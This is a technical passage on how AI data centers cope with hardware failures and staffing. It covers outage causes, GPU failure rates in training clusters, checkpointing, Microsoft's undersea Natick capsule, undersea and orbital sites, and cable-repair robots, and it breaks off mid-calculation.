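Van Loo's staffing calculation gives the right crew for normal running, when faults arrive one at a time. A recovery crew has to be large enough for the most jobs that must be done by hand at once, even if that happens once in ten years. The rest of the time, most of that crew would have little urgent work. Restarting a power grid after a complete collapse poses the same problem on a much larger scale.

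Booth considers three people normal for a night shift. Ron Davis, a vice president at Uptime Institute, wouldn't say whether three or seven was right for Sydney without doing the calculation for that site. He had seen other sites where, as in Sydney, the chilled water warmed too quickly for the chillers to restart. He recommends a large library of emergency procedures that crews practice in drills. A drill with a dozen failed chillers might have exposed the bad restart order in one evening.

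Data centers can also call in outside contractors, who Booth says typically offer to come within four hours. In Sydney, less than three hours passed between the dip and the decision to shut down the halls. The response to a cooling failure therefore depends on the people already on site.

Operators can bring in extra staff before trouble they can see coming, such as a snowstorm, but not before a lightning strike. Before a snowstorm in January 2026, the IT company Ensono had three to five technicians move into its North Carolina data center for 48 hours, with bedding and full refrigerators. *How data center pros handle a snow day* (Hurley, 2026) reports that they checked the generators and fuel lines every hour. When the diesel in one line was about to turn to gel in the cold, they restarted the generator to get it flowing again. At DataBank, which has more than 70 data centers, engineers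 at a site outside the storm watch remotely for odd temperatures and leaks while others sleep on cots next to the equipment.

### People also cause outages

People played a direct or indirect part in 66 to 80% of serious incidents in Uptime Institute's 2025 outage report, according to ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages*. Failure to follow procedures is still the most common cause of outages from human error in Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026). FMLink's *Uptime’s 7th annual data center outage analysis shows improvement but new risks* reports that this cause's share had risen by ten percentage points the year before. Unclear procedures and faulty installation are also common causes.

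Power failures caused 45% of the most serious outages in 2025, down from 54% in 2024, according to ServerNews' *Uptime Institute*, a Russian summary of the 2026 report. Cooling failures seem to be rarer. These categories overlap with human error, since a technician who opens the wrong breaker causes a power failure. The percentages are shares of a shrinking number, since outages per site have fallen for five years in a row.

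The figure of 66 to 80% is a weak argument for empty data centers because "indirect" human errors can include a manager's approval of a bad procedure years earlier and hundreds of miles away. In Sydney, the problem was the instructions the technicians followed. An empty building would prevent slips at the switchgear, but not mistakes in its design or software.

Uptime Institute warns that more automation can cause its own problems. An outage at Azure's Sweden Central region on 29 September 2026 is an example. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes how a routine software update sent about 20 times the normal traffic to a service that Azure's AI models depend on. The service ran as many identical copies, and an automatic health check restarted any copy that couldn't reach its database. The database was working, but the network connections to it were full. Each restart left fewer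 copies to handle the load, so more of them failed the check and restarted.

Customers had trouble reaching the AI models for almost six hours. Engineers first tried adding copies and computing power, which didn't help. Then they changed the health check so it no longer depended on the connection, and the service recovered within 18 minutes. Nobody had to work on the hardware, but it took people more than five hours to find what was wrong with the automation.

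## Hardware failures in AI training clusters and who repairs them

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). The GPUs all work on one job and exchange results after every step, so if one fails, the whole job usually stops. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. There were also 47 planned interruptions.

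Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. (The published table lists the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but 148 is 35.3% of 419, and the table's counts add up to 419 only if 148 is correct.) Even so, the cluster spent over 90% of the time on useful training. The job needed "significant manual intervention" only three times, and software handled the other problems.

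Those three interventions were to restart the job. Replacing a dead GPU is separate work that can wait until the job is running again, and Meta evidently didn't count it.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, the Llama 3 rate works out at about 3.8, so the later job was interrupted roughly 40% less often for its size. Hardware again accounted for 78% of interruptions, but the causes had changed.

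| Cause of interruption | Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Drives and GPUs failing on the server's internal connections | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Wrong results without an error message | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
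| Everything else | 72 (17%) | 188 (28%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in faulty GPUs to fixes for particular failure types and to the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Some of the new failures came from a firmware bug that locked storage drives into read-only mode.

### From a fault to a restart

The systems that Meta, Microsoft and others describe get a job going again in roughly these steps:

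1. **Detect the fault.** GPUs report many faults with an error code. Others show up only because the job hangs, with thousands of GPUs waiting for a message that never comes.
2. **Find the server.** Meta's software works out which GPU the others are waiting for, in under five seconds. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it picked the right server 97.8% of the time and narrowed the rest down to a few candidates.
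3. **Take it out of service.** The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers, stops giving it work.
4. **Bring in a spare.** Meta's cloud can take up to five minutes to allocate servers for a whole new job. Keeping a few spare GPUs on standby avoids most of that wait.
5. **Restart from a checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. The GPUs reconnect, load the latest one and repeat whatever work came after it.
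6. **Request a repair.** If a reset or reboot doesn't clear the fault, the software opens a repair ticket and attaches its diagnosis.
7. **Test the replacement.** The server or its substitute has to pass a set of tests before it gets new work.

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure, but saving them also takes time. If a save takes time *δ*, failures come every *M* on average, and the cluster saves at intervals of *T*, the share of time lost is about

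*δ* ÷ *T* + *T* ÷ (2*M*),

because a failure wipes out half an interval on average. The loss is smallest when *T* = √(2*δM*), which IBM uses to set its checkpoint interval, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024).

The software company Lablup measured how long saves took and how often training failed on a cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 servers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that a save took 18 seconds and the training runs failed every 56 hours, which gives an ideal interval of 45 minutes between saves, but the cluster saved every 2.2 hours for most of the run. A failure erased about an hour of training on average, and restarting usually took another half hour.

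### Ninety-eight percent automatic, or one in three

Microsoft Research automated most of its recovery in a few months. *SIGMA* (2025) covers a cluster of up to 2,144 AI chips of a new kind, whose failure patterns were still poorly documented. The average time from interruption to resumption fell from 2.52 hours in March 2025 to under 10 minutes in July. Over the same months, the share of hardware failures from which the software recovered without human help rose from 43% to 98%. (Microsoft also writes that recovery in March relied entirely on operators, which doesn't fit the 43%, so the starting point is uncertain.)

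The software uses rules to identify known faults. For an unknown fault, a language model compares measurements across the servers until it finds the server whose measurements differ from the rest. Another AI system then writes a new rule so the software can recognize the same fault next time.

Lablup's results were much worse. *From Detection to Recovery* describes software that simply restarted a failed job after about 11 minutes and kept retrying if it failed again. Only 4 of 12 such series of retries got training running again. Most of the others failed because of software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix, and one job failed 30 times in a row. When the retries worked, the median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours when operators restarted the job. The slowest manual recovery took 53 hours, and Lablup blames such delays on failures at night or on weekends.

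Microsoft's success rate covers only hardware failures, while Lablup's covers every series of retries, whatever caused the first failure. Microsoft's software also found and removed the faulty server before restarting the job, which Lablup's retries did not always do.

The hardest faults still need experts. In Meta's later job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including wrong results that no hardware check had caught. Salpekar and colleagues traced them to seven servers, in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion numbers suddenly jumped to huge values. Although these investigations were slow, they were control work rather than upkeep.

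### The broken server still needs a technician

After a restart, the job runs on a spare server, but the broken one still needs repair. At Microsoft, an Azure team receives the ticket, takes the broken server out of rotation and arranges the repair. *SIGMA* puts the time to get a replacement server into service at about five hours, including finding the fault and testing the new server. This is a best case that assumes working replacements are available. Microsoft says the main bottleneck in repairs is the servicing schedule for the chips.

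Each month, 2 to 5% of IBM's servers had hardware failures, many of which the vendor had to repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). IBM's monitoring system sent staff a chat message when a server crashed or a GPU failed, so that they could remove the server and restart the job. In a simulation for *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) assume that a hardware repair takes three to five days, but they suspect this is optimistic for parts in high demand.

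Operators therefore keep enough spares to cover the wait. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a cluster that had hardware problems almost every week and kept four spare servers for 60 in use, or 6.7%. Lablup's cluster had three for 60, and Microsoft's users held back about 3.4% of the cluster. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that a 32,000-GPU job could need 7.6% when its GPUs work in tightly linked groups of 64. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from a research supercomputer to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity.

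Nominal spare servers may not be available when a job needs them. In Lablup's cluster, operators gave small jobs to servers they distrusted after slowdowns, to keep them out of the big job. This often used up all three spares. Another time, technicians had replaced broken hardware but nobody had renewed the GPU software licenses, so the servers couldn't rejoin and the automatic retries failed for hours.

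If an eight-GPU server draws 10 kilowatts, a campus with 100 MW of IT power has 10,000 of them. At IBM's rates, roughly 200 to 500 would fail each month, or 7 to 16 a day. The 25 server and network technicians in the earlier 100 MW example could easily handle those repairs.

Meta's Hyperion campus, at 5 gigawatts, would have 330 to 820 failures a day. If a third of its 1,000 planned workers were server technicians, as in the example, they could spend two to five hours on each failure. That is probably enough to swap parts, but the technicians also have to install new servers and run cables. On these numbers, Meta's staffing plan looks tight but possible, even without the robots that Microsoft and Meta are developing for such repairs.

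### How long a cluster would last without repairs

Suppose nobody repairs anything, and every working GPU is equally likely to fail at any time. The number still working after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^(−*rt*),

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *r* is the failure rate per year. Half of them are gone after ln 2 ÷ *r* years, the half-life.

The Llama 3 counts give a first value for *r*. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 148 + 72 = 220 interruptions among 16,384 GPUs in 54 days, so

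*r* = 220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09 per year.

If each of these interruptions were a permanent failure of one GPU, 9% of the GPUs would fail per year and their half-life would be 7.6 years.

But the software usually removes a whole server even if only one GPU in it is faulty, so an eight-GPU server counts as working only while all eight GPUs work. The chance that they all still work after time *t* is (e^(−*rt*))⁸ = e^(−8*rt*), so the server's failure rate is eight times that of a single GPU and its half-life is about a year.

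| Source of the rate | What one fault disables | Failures per unit per year | Half-life | Still working after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GPU and memory faults | One GPU | 0.09 | 7.6 years | 64% |
| Llama 3, GPU and memory faults | Eight-GPU server | 0.73 | 11 months | 3% |
| Meta's later job, same two causes | Eight-GPU server | 0.25 | 33 months | 28% |
| IBM, 2% a month | One server | 0.24 | 35 months | 30% |
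| IBM, 5% a month | One server | 0.60 | 14 months | 5% |

In the rows for whole servers, the half-life is about one to three years. It could be much longer if the cluster's software were changed to use the seven good GPUs in a server with one bad one.

### Why the real curve would look different

The half-lives from Meta's data are too short because they treat every interruption as a permanent failure, which it often isn't. Rebooting the server cleared many of the faults in Meta's later job. One bad machine can also be counted several times, as with the seven servers that accounted for 37 interruptions. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, but *From Detection to Recovery* describes only one GPU that had to be replaced.

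Counts from different companies are also hard to compare. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, achieved 97% useful training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, despite 38,236 explicit failures. That would be about four failures per GPU, so most of them can't have been dead GPUs, and the count may well include failures from other jobs.

It isn't clear which parts fail most often. Cui and colleagues found that errors in GPU memory were over 30 times rarer than errors in the rest of the GPU, but memory was the top cause of interruptions in Meta's later job. Cui and colleagues counted errors on a mix of older and newer GPUs, while Meta counted how often one job stopped, which may explain part of the gap.

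The model also assumes a constant failure rate, but real rates change with age. New hardware can be very unreliable. Microsoft's cluster started out with 5.5 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 chips, more than ten times Meta's later rate per chip. Parts can also fail faster as they wear out. GPU memory has spare rows that replace defective ones, and one of Lablup's GPUs used up more than 200 of them, most within a single week. The GPU never reported an error code, but its server eventually stopped detecting it. Failure rates also depend on surroundings. Servers in Microsoft's sealed undersea capsule failed less often than similar ones on land.

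The biggest omission is the equipment that servers share. A dead switch cuts off many working servers at once, and a failed cooling system can shut down a whole hall, as it did in Sydney, so the real curve would have sudden drops. Power supplies caused only 3 of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions, and cooling only 2 of the 678 in Meta's later job, but people were maintaining both buildings, so these counts don't show how long pumps and power supplies would last without maintenance.

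### Why training stops before inference

The half-life is little help in estimating how long a training job can run if it needs nearly the whole cluster, because the job stops as soon as too few servers are working. Lablup's scheduler, for example, starts a 60-server job only when it has all 60. At IBM's failure rates, the cluster would lose its three spares in one to two and a half months, and after that someone would have to set up a smaller job.

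Each failure does more damage when GPUs are tightly linked. Arfeen and colleagues studied training in which groups of 64 GPUs split every layer of the model among them, so that one failure idles the whole group. If 0.1% of 32,768 GPUs fail, and the 33 failed GPUs are all in different groups, then 2,112 GPUs (33 × 64) are idled, or 6.4% of the cluster. Under the decay model with the Llama 3 rate, such groups would have a half-life of only six weeks if nobody repaired them or rearranged their GPUs. Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a damaged group keep running with fewer GPUs, for example 62, and a smaller share of the work. In their simulations this kept the loss to about 3% even with many failures, but nobody has shown it on a cluster of that size.

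Larger jobs also restart more often. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. A restart takes up to 10 of those minutes, leaving 44% of the time for training. To reduce this loss, they split the cluster into large groups that each train a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue. They estimate that this raises useful training time to 80%.

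At the rate they measured on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would have a failure about every 50 minutes rather than every 18, and even the old method would leave about 80% of the time for training. But failures per server may become more common in a larger network. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that link failures alone would stop a 100,000-GPU job within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

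A part can also slow a training job down without failing. Ferrero and colleagues describe links that run at a fraction of their normal speed, for 72 minutes on average when congestion is the cause and for longer when the hardware is at fault. All the other GPUs have to wait for the slow one. These slowdowns are harder to find than crashes because they may not set off an alarm.

Running a finished model for users, called inference, tolerates failures much better than training does. A company runs many copies of the model, so a failure affects only the users of one copy, and software can send their requests to another. The model doesn't change while it runs, so there is no training progress to lose. A cluster that lost half its servers could still serve roughly half as many users, as long as its network, power and cooling held up. It would need enough working chips for at least one copy, which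 can be a large number. Li and colleagues cite at least 320 GPUs for one stage of running DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model.

A copy can recover from the loss of one of its chips. Li and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, simulated a chip failure in a copy of DeepSeek V3 running on 80 chips. Their software dropped the failed chip and had the copy running again in 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart. They designed the software assuming that the chip might never come back.

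This works partly because DeepSeek V3 consists of many "experts", smaller networks that each process part of the input. Most chips hold a few experts, and if a chip fails and no other chip has a copy of its experts, the model can run without them. With 1 in 32 experts missing, the average score on ten tests fell only from 68.3% to about 68%. Larger losses hurt some skills far more than others. When Li and colleagues removed the quarter of the experts that each test used most, the average fell to 62.5%, but the score on grade-school math problems fell from 64% to 32%.

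## Data centers with nobody inside: Microsoft's undersea capsule and its successors

From June 2018 to July 2020, Microsoft ran a data center that no technician could enter. Its Project Natick team had sealed 864 servers in a steel capsule and lowered it 117 feet (36 meters) to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Nobody could repair broken equipment until a barge raised the capsule. The experiment is probably the best public evidence on how well ordinary servers run without hands-on maintenance, although its main result depends on just 14 broken servers.

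### Two years on the seafloor

The idea came from an employee who had served on a US Navy submarine. In 2015 the team tested it with a smaller capsule, which spent 105 days off the US Pacific coast. The Orkney capsule was about the size of a shipping container and held 12 racks, which together drew 240 kilowatts, according to Microsoft. At 20 kilowatts each, the racks were dense for their time, but the densest AI racks now draw more than five times as much.

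The team filled the capsule with dry nitrogen at normal air pressure and used the surrounding seawater for cooling. The Orkney grid supplied the power. Engineers on land ran the servers over a network connection, and software monitored them for signs of failure. More than 18 groups inside Microsoft used the machines.

The remote connection also took human work. In 2020 the pandemic delayed the retrieval, and the team found that its link to the company's network would shut down at the end of May. New equipment would have taken two to three months to arrive. Network engineers instead built a new encrypted connection entirely in software, without touching the capsule, and this kept the servers online until the team retrieved it (Microsoft, 2020). Without the engineers' work, the team might have lost data from the experiment.

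The barge crew raised the capsule on 9 July 2020, after 25 months and 8 days. Lowering and raising it each took a full day and required unusually calm seas. Microsoft had designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance, so the test covered less than half of that period and can't show how quickly the servers would have worn out later.

### Fourteen broken servers

Data Center Dynamics gives the counts in DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. Six of 855 servers failed at sea, and eight of 135 failed in a comparison group that ran in a couple of racks in a normal data center. (Microsoft's own total for the capsule is 864, but nine extra servers hardly change the result.) Both groups had the same hardware, according to heise online's *Microsoft no longer sinks servers in the sea*. The shares that failed were

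6 ÷ 855 ≈ 0.70% at sea and 8 ÷ 135 ≈ 5.93% on land.

The land servers failed 8.4 times as often, which is where Microsoft's "one-eighth" comes from. About 0.3% of the servers at sea failed per year, compared with just under 3% on land.

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference in failures. If location made no difference and the 14 failures fell at random among the 990 servers, the land group would get about two of them on average. It would get eight or more only about once in 7,000 tries.

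The size of the advantage is much less certain. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to 24. If two of the land failures had happened at sea instead, the ratio would have been 4.7.

Even that interval is too narrow if the failures weren't independent. Servers in the same rack share power equipment and often come from the same batch, so one bad part or one clumsy repair can damage several of them. The eight land failures could have come from two or three separate mishaps. At the sea rate, the land group would have lost about one server, so the claimed eightfold difference is a difference of about seven failures.

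### Nitrogen, steady temperatures or no people

Microsoft gives two main explanations. Nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was there to jostle the parts while replacing something else. The capsule also kept out humidity, and the sea kept the temperature steady. In 2020 the team called its explanation a hypothesis and sent the failed servers, some cables and samples of the capsule's gas to headquarters for analysis. The project's website still describes the data as under review.

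The experiment changed all of these conditions at once, so the failure counts can't show which one mattered. An operator on land would need to know that before choosing what to change. If it was the steady temperature, better cooling controls might be enough. If it was the nitrogen, the operator would have to seal the hall and send technicians in with breathing equipment. If it was the lack of people, keeping them out would help even in ordinary air. Hong and colleagues point out that moving one cable can disturb its neighbors, which makes this last explanation plausible but doesn't show how many of the seven extra failures people caused.

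A better test would use three rooms on land with the same servers: an ordinary one, a sealed one with ordinary air, and a sealed one with nitrogen. It would also need many more servers, because with failure rates this low, a room of 135 would often have only one or two failures a year.

### Why Microsoft stopped

Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had ended the undersea work. Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's cloud operations, told DCD, "My team worked on it, and it worked." She did not directly explain why it ended, but said Microsoft's research had become more focused. Heise online suspects that the AI boom contributed to the decision.

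That would fit the objection from Mark Seymour, an engineer at Cadence Design Systems, in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*. He says companies can't easily upgrade servers at the bottom of the sea, so undersea data centers are a poor way to stay flexible in a fast-changing industry. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center*, the team planned to leave servers in place for five years at a time when most hyperscale companies replaced theirs every three.

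Ben Cutler, who led the project, said in 2020 that server losses were well below the level at which, by his cost model, a capsule would become worse value than a data center on land, so broken servers were apparently not the problem. Scale may have been a bigger obstacle. A campus with 100 MW of IT power would need more than 400 capsules of this size, each with its own cables and its own day of calm weather. Canakci (2026), in *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China*, reports that industry experts consider the concept technically viable but hard to scale economically.

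Microsoft still uses Natick as a research platform, for example to study cooling servers by immersing them in liquid, and Walsh said the company had learned how vibration affects servers. Microsoft also opened several of its patents to other companies in 2021 as part of the Low-Carbon Patent Pledge, according to Computing. In Microsoft's announcement of the Orkney capsule, Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, said that the team was learning about disk failures, rack design and cooling, and that the lessons would carry over to the company's normal data centers (quoted in Redmondmag, 2018).

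### China's undersea data centers

Chinese companies have since sold computing from the seafloor. The first commercial site opened in November 2023 off Lingshui, on Hainan island, according to Qilu Evening News' *深海“数据心脏”硬核突围* (2026). DCD describes it as a single 1,433-ton structure. ITPro reports 100 units off nearby Sanya, a figure that is hard to reconcile with DCD's description and may be a planned total.

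A second site, 10 kilometers off Shanghai's Lingang district, started up in February 2026 and entered full commercial operation in May. Its first phase is one 2.3 MW undersea module, according to Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026). The module holds 192 racks, according to Sözcü's *Karada yer kalmayınca dev sistemi okyanusa indirdiler*, or about 12 kilowatts per rack. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) gives 24 MW as the planned capacity, but most reports make the site sound as if it were already that large. Tom's Hardware's *World's first offshore wind-powered underwater data center has entered full operation* calls it a 24 MW facility, and Canakci also gives 24 MW as its total capacity. Construction of the second phase had not begun by late June. The developers eventually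 want 500 MW.

At Lingang, the servers sit underwater in a 1,950-ton cabin and the power equipment sits on a steel platform above the water, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). This makes maintenance much cheaper, because workers can service the electrical gear without raising the cabin. The site also has an onshore control center, so a headcount would have to include the control-room staff as well as the platform's maintenance crews.

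The site probably also depends on the land grid for power. Caixin Global reports that it has a grid connection and diesel generators, and that HiCloud, the company that built it, buys its electricity through the state grid. Qilu Evening News claims that the site runs on wind power with no connection to the land grid. Caixin Global is more convincing because it gives the price of the electricity, about 0.75 yuan per kilowatt-hour. If its report is right, the site needs diesel deliveries and people to maintain the generators, like a data center on land.

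When sensors detect a fault in a cabin, the system cuts the power and moves the work to other cabins, according to Qilu Evening News. Only one cabin has been installed so far, so the work would have to go to a data center elsewhere. In May 2026 China Telecom, one of the site's customers, moved computing jobs from Lingang to a data center more than 4,000 kilometers away in Xinjiang, but Caixin Global calls such transfers largely experimental.

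Repairs inside the cabin would require an underwater robot or a large crane ship. Lingang has not been running for long, and Qilu Evening News gives no count of failed servers, so it's too early to tell whether Natick's low failure rate also holds for AI hardware. Lingang could be a useful test because its cabin, like Natick's, contains inert gas, and its GPU servers reportedly run at full load.

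### Computing in orbit

A satellite is even harder to visit. Starcloud, an American startup, launched one in November 2025 with a single Nvidia H100, a GPU that many data centers use for AI. The satellite showed that such a chip can work in space, but one chip is too small a sample to estimate a failure rate.

Companies have announced plans for larger projects. Google presented Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and aimed to launch two test satellites with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites.

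Operators on the ground can restart a satellite's computer, switch off a faulty part or move work to another satellite, but they can't replace a chip. They also can't easily bring the satellite back and reload it, as Microsoft meant to do with its capsules, so every replacement needs a new satellite and another launch. Carrying spare chips raises the cost of the launch, even before they are needed, because they add weight.

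### Failing in place

Undersea and orbital data centers both use an approach engineers call failing in place. Software switches off a broken server and moves its work to the others. The site has enough spare servers to cover the expected losses. When too many have failed or the hardware is out of date, the operator retires the whole unit. Microsoft planned to use each capsule for at least 20 years, raising it about every five years to install new servers.

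Designers of a sealed capsule don't have to leave room for people. Data Center Frontier points out that the racks can be designed to shed heat rather than to give a technician access to every part. The operator also needs no stock of replacement parts.

The price is hardware that sits idle, either as a spare or because it is broken. Under the same decay model as for GPUs, with a failure rate of *r* per year, an operator who needs *N* working servers after *L* years has to install

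*N* × e^(*rL*).

The table applies this to Natick's two groups and to the range of monthly failure rates that IBM reported for its GPU servers.

| Source of the failure rate | *r* per year | Servers to install for 100 working after 2 years | Servers to install for 100 working after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natick, at sea | 0.003 | 101 | 102 |
| Natick, on land | 0.029 | 106 | 116 |
| IBM, 2% a month | 0.24 | 162 | 332 |
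| IBM, 5% a month | 0.60 | 332 | 2,009 |

The IBM rows overstate the losses to the extent that a reboot can bring a failed server back, but the gap is still very large. Leaving failed servers in place costs almost nothing at Natick's undersea failure rate, while at IBM's rates an operator would have to buy three to 20 times the servers it needs or retire the unit much sooner.

Nobody has shown that a sealed capsule would make GPU servers eight times as reliable. If it did, IBM's failure rates would fall to 3 to 7.5% a year, and 14 to 31% of the servers would still have failed after five years. Natick's servers were also much easier to cool, because they drew about 280 watts each, compared with roughly 10 kilowatts for an eight-GPU server.

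### Why AI campuses still repair their servers

Whether to leave failed servers in place depends mainly on whether a repair visit costs more than the hardware it would save. At sea, a visit means hiring a ship and waiting for calm weather, so it's cheaper to abandon a few servers, whereas on a campus a technician can walk over with a spare part.

The 100 MW example campus had 25 server and network technicians. At the $88,000 median salary, they would earn $11 million over five years. Building a campus of that size would cost about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's estimate for Prometheus, so if failures idled 1% of it, $38 million of equipment would stand unused. This comparison is rough, because technicians cost more than their salaries and the campus figure covers more than servers. Even so, removing the technicians would save money only if the hardware were far cheaper or the technicians far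 more expensive.

A capsule that keeps losing servers is better suited to inference or ordinary cloud work than to large training jobs, which tolerate failures poorly.

Upgrades are another obstacle. The owner of a sealed unit can't replace its chips, cables or cooling until it is brought back up, and companies competing on AI models want the newest chips as soon as they can get them. On land, they can refit one hall while the next keeps running.

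Liquid cooling makes it more important that technicians can reach the servers. The most common design pipes liquid to a metal plate on each chip, and this adds hoses, joints and pumps that can leak or clog. A small leak that a technician could fix in minutes might disable a whole rack if nobody can reach it. Seymour notes that people already complain about servicing servers immersed in tanks of liquid on land.

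AI campuses have adopted part of this approach. They have enough spares to let a broken server wait days for a technician, but they don't leave it broken for five years. When DCD asked Walsh whether Microsoft could use robots to run data centers without people, she said the company was interested in robots mainly because some of its new servers would be too heavy to push by hand.

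## Robots that replace cables and server parts: Microsoft and Meta

When a part breaks, a data center's operator can send a technician or leave the part broken until retiring the whole unit. Repair robots would give the operator a third option. Microsoft and Meta are both testing robots that handle network cables and transceivers, but people still watch them or step in when they fail. The robots Meta already uses at several sites move racks and count stock but don't make repairs.

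### The repair ladder for a network link

Many faulty network links still work part of the time. Hong and colleagues describe "flapping" links, which alternate between normal service and heavy data loss. A speck of dirt on the end of a fiber can cause this, and the fault may come and go with temperature, humidity or vibration. Technicians often can't tell which part is to blame, so they start with the easiest repair.

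| Step | What it involves | Microsoft's robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reseat the transceiver | Pull it out, wait a few seconds, push it back in | A prototype usually manages this by itself |
| 2. Clean the connection | Separate fiber and transceiver, inspect and clean both, reassemble them | A prototype does this and calls a person if the parts fail inspection |
| 3. Replace the transceiver | Plug in a spare | Planned in 2024, with demonstrations of parts of the task since |
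| 4. Replace the cable | Lay new fiber in the channels beside and above the racks | Left out of the 2024 prototypes |
| 5. Replace the switch or network card | Take out and install larger equipment | Left out of the 2024 prototypes |

Reseating a transceiver may work because it scrapes the contacts, which can corrode even if they are gold, and because it forces the transceiver to reboot. Cleaning is harder because a link that carries 800 gigabits per second uses eight fibers in one cable, and a technician has to inspect each of them. Cleaning isn't always possible, because many cables come from the factory with the transceivers permanently attached.

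Hong and colleagues don't report what share of faults each step fixes, which matters a great deal for staffing. A robot that can only reseat and clean would save most of the work if those steps fixed nine in ten faulty links, but far less if they fixed half, because the later steps take a technician much longer.

### A gripper and a cleaning unit

Microsoft built a separate machine for each of the first two steps. One is an arm with a slim gripper that slides between the cables, eases them apart and takes hold of the transceiver's pull tab. It presses only on the transceiver, never on the fiber or its connector.

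The other is a cleaning unit. A technician or the arm plugs in a transceiver with its cable attached. The unit separates the two, photographs the end of each fiber, cleans whatever fails inspection and reconnects the cable to the transceiver. It inspects eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. Unlike the usual hand tools, its camera never touches the fiber, which reduces damage. If the unit can't confirm that the parts are clean, it calls for a technician. The whole job, including unplugging the transceiver and plugging it back in, took a few minutes in 2024. Data Center Dynamics described both machines as prototypes.

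A few minutes is not much faster than a person could do it. The larger saving is in the wait, since a repair ticket often sits for days before a technician gets to it. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a link failure every half hour, as in the estimate that Ferrero and colleagues cite. That is 48 failures a day, and the average number of links out of service is

failures per day × days until repair.

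If 48 links fail each day and each waits two days for repair, an average of 96 are down at any time. If a robot fixed each one within ten minutes, the average would be about a third of a link (48 × 10 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day). An operator could then keep fewer spare links and servers idle, at least for the faults that a robot can fix.

Hong and colleagues also want the cloud's own software to control the robots, so that it could move traffic off the cables an arm is about to touch. When a technician's sleeve brushes a cable, nobody knows until the data loss shows up. Robots could also do preventive work at quiet times. If several transceivers on one switch have needed reseating, a robot could reseat the others before they fail. Operators seldom do this today because it takes up technicians' time and can cause new faults.

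This arrangement creates a new risk, because an intruder who took over the software could pull out cables. Hong and colleagues list security among the unsolved problems.

### Twenty-five successes in thirty tries

Microsoft's researchers published a test of the reseating robot in 2025. Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, in *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding*, describe how it finds its way through the cables:

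1. Two cameras photograph the pull tab. Software marks five points on it and works out where they are in space.
2. More photographs go into a three-dimensional model of the cables. A model of the whole switch needs pictures from over 50 positions and takes a few minutes. A rougher one of the area around the target needs about six pictures and takes seconds.
3. A planning program looks for the shortest path to a spot just below the tab. Ordinary planning programs avoid every obstacle, but here there is often no free path, so the gripper may push cables aside or down. It may not push them upwards, because a cable above the gripper could end up in its grasp along with the target.
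4. The gripper closes on the transceiver, pulls it out far enough to disconnect it and pushes it back in.

The planner succeeded in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes, where it received the exact position of every cable and didn't have to rely on cameras. The complete system, using a real robot and a new cable arrangement each time, succeeded in 25 of 30 trials (83.3%). With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. Most failures were at the ends of the switch, where ties bundle the cables together. The robot generally didn't damage neighboring cables.

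That rate may be good enough for single repairs. Of the 48 link failures a day in the example, the robot would leave about eight to a technician even if reseating cured them all. It is much too low for preventive work. The simulated switch had 18 ports in a row. If each attempt succeeds with a chance of 83.3%, the chance of reseating all 18 without a failure is

0.833¹⁸ ≈ 4%,

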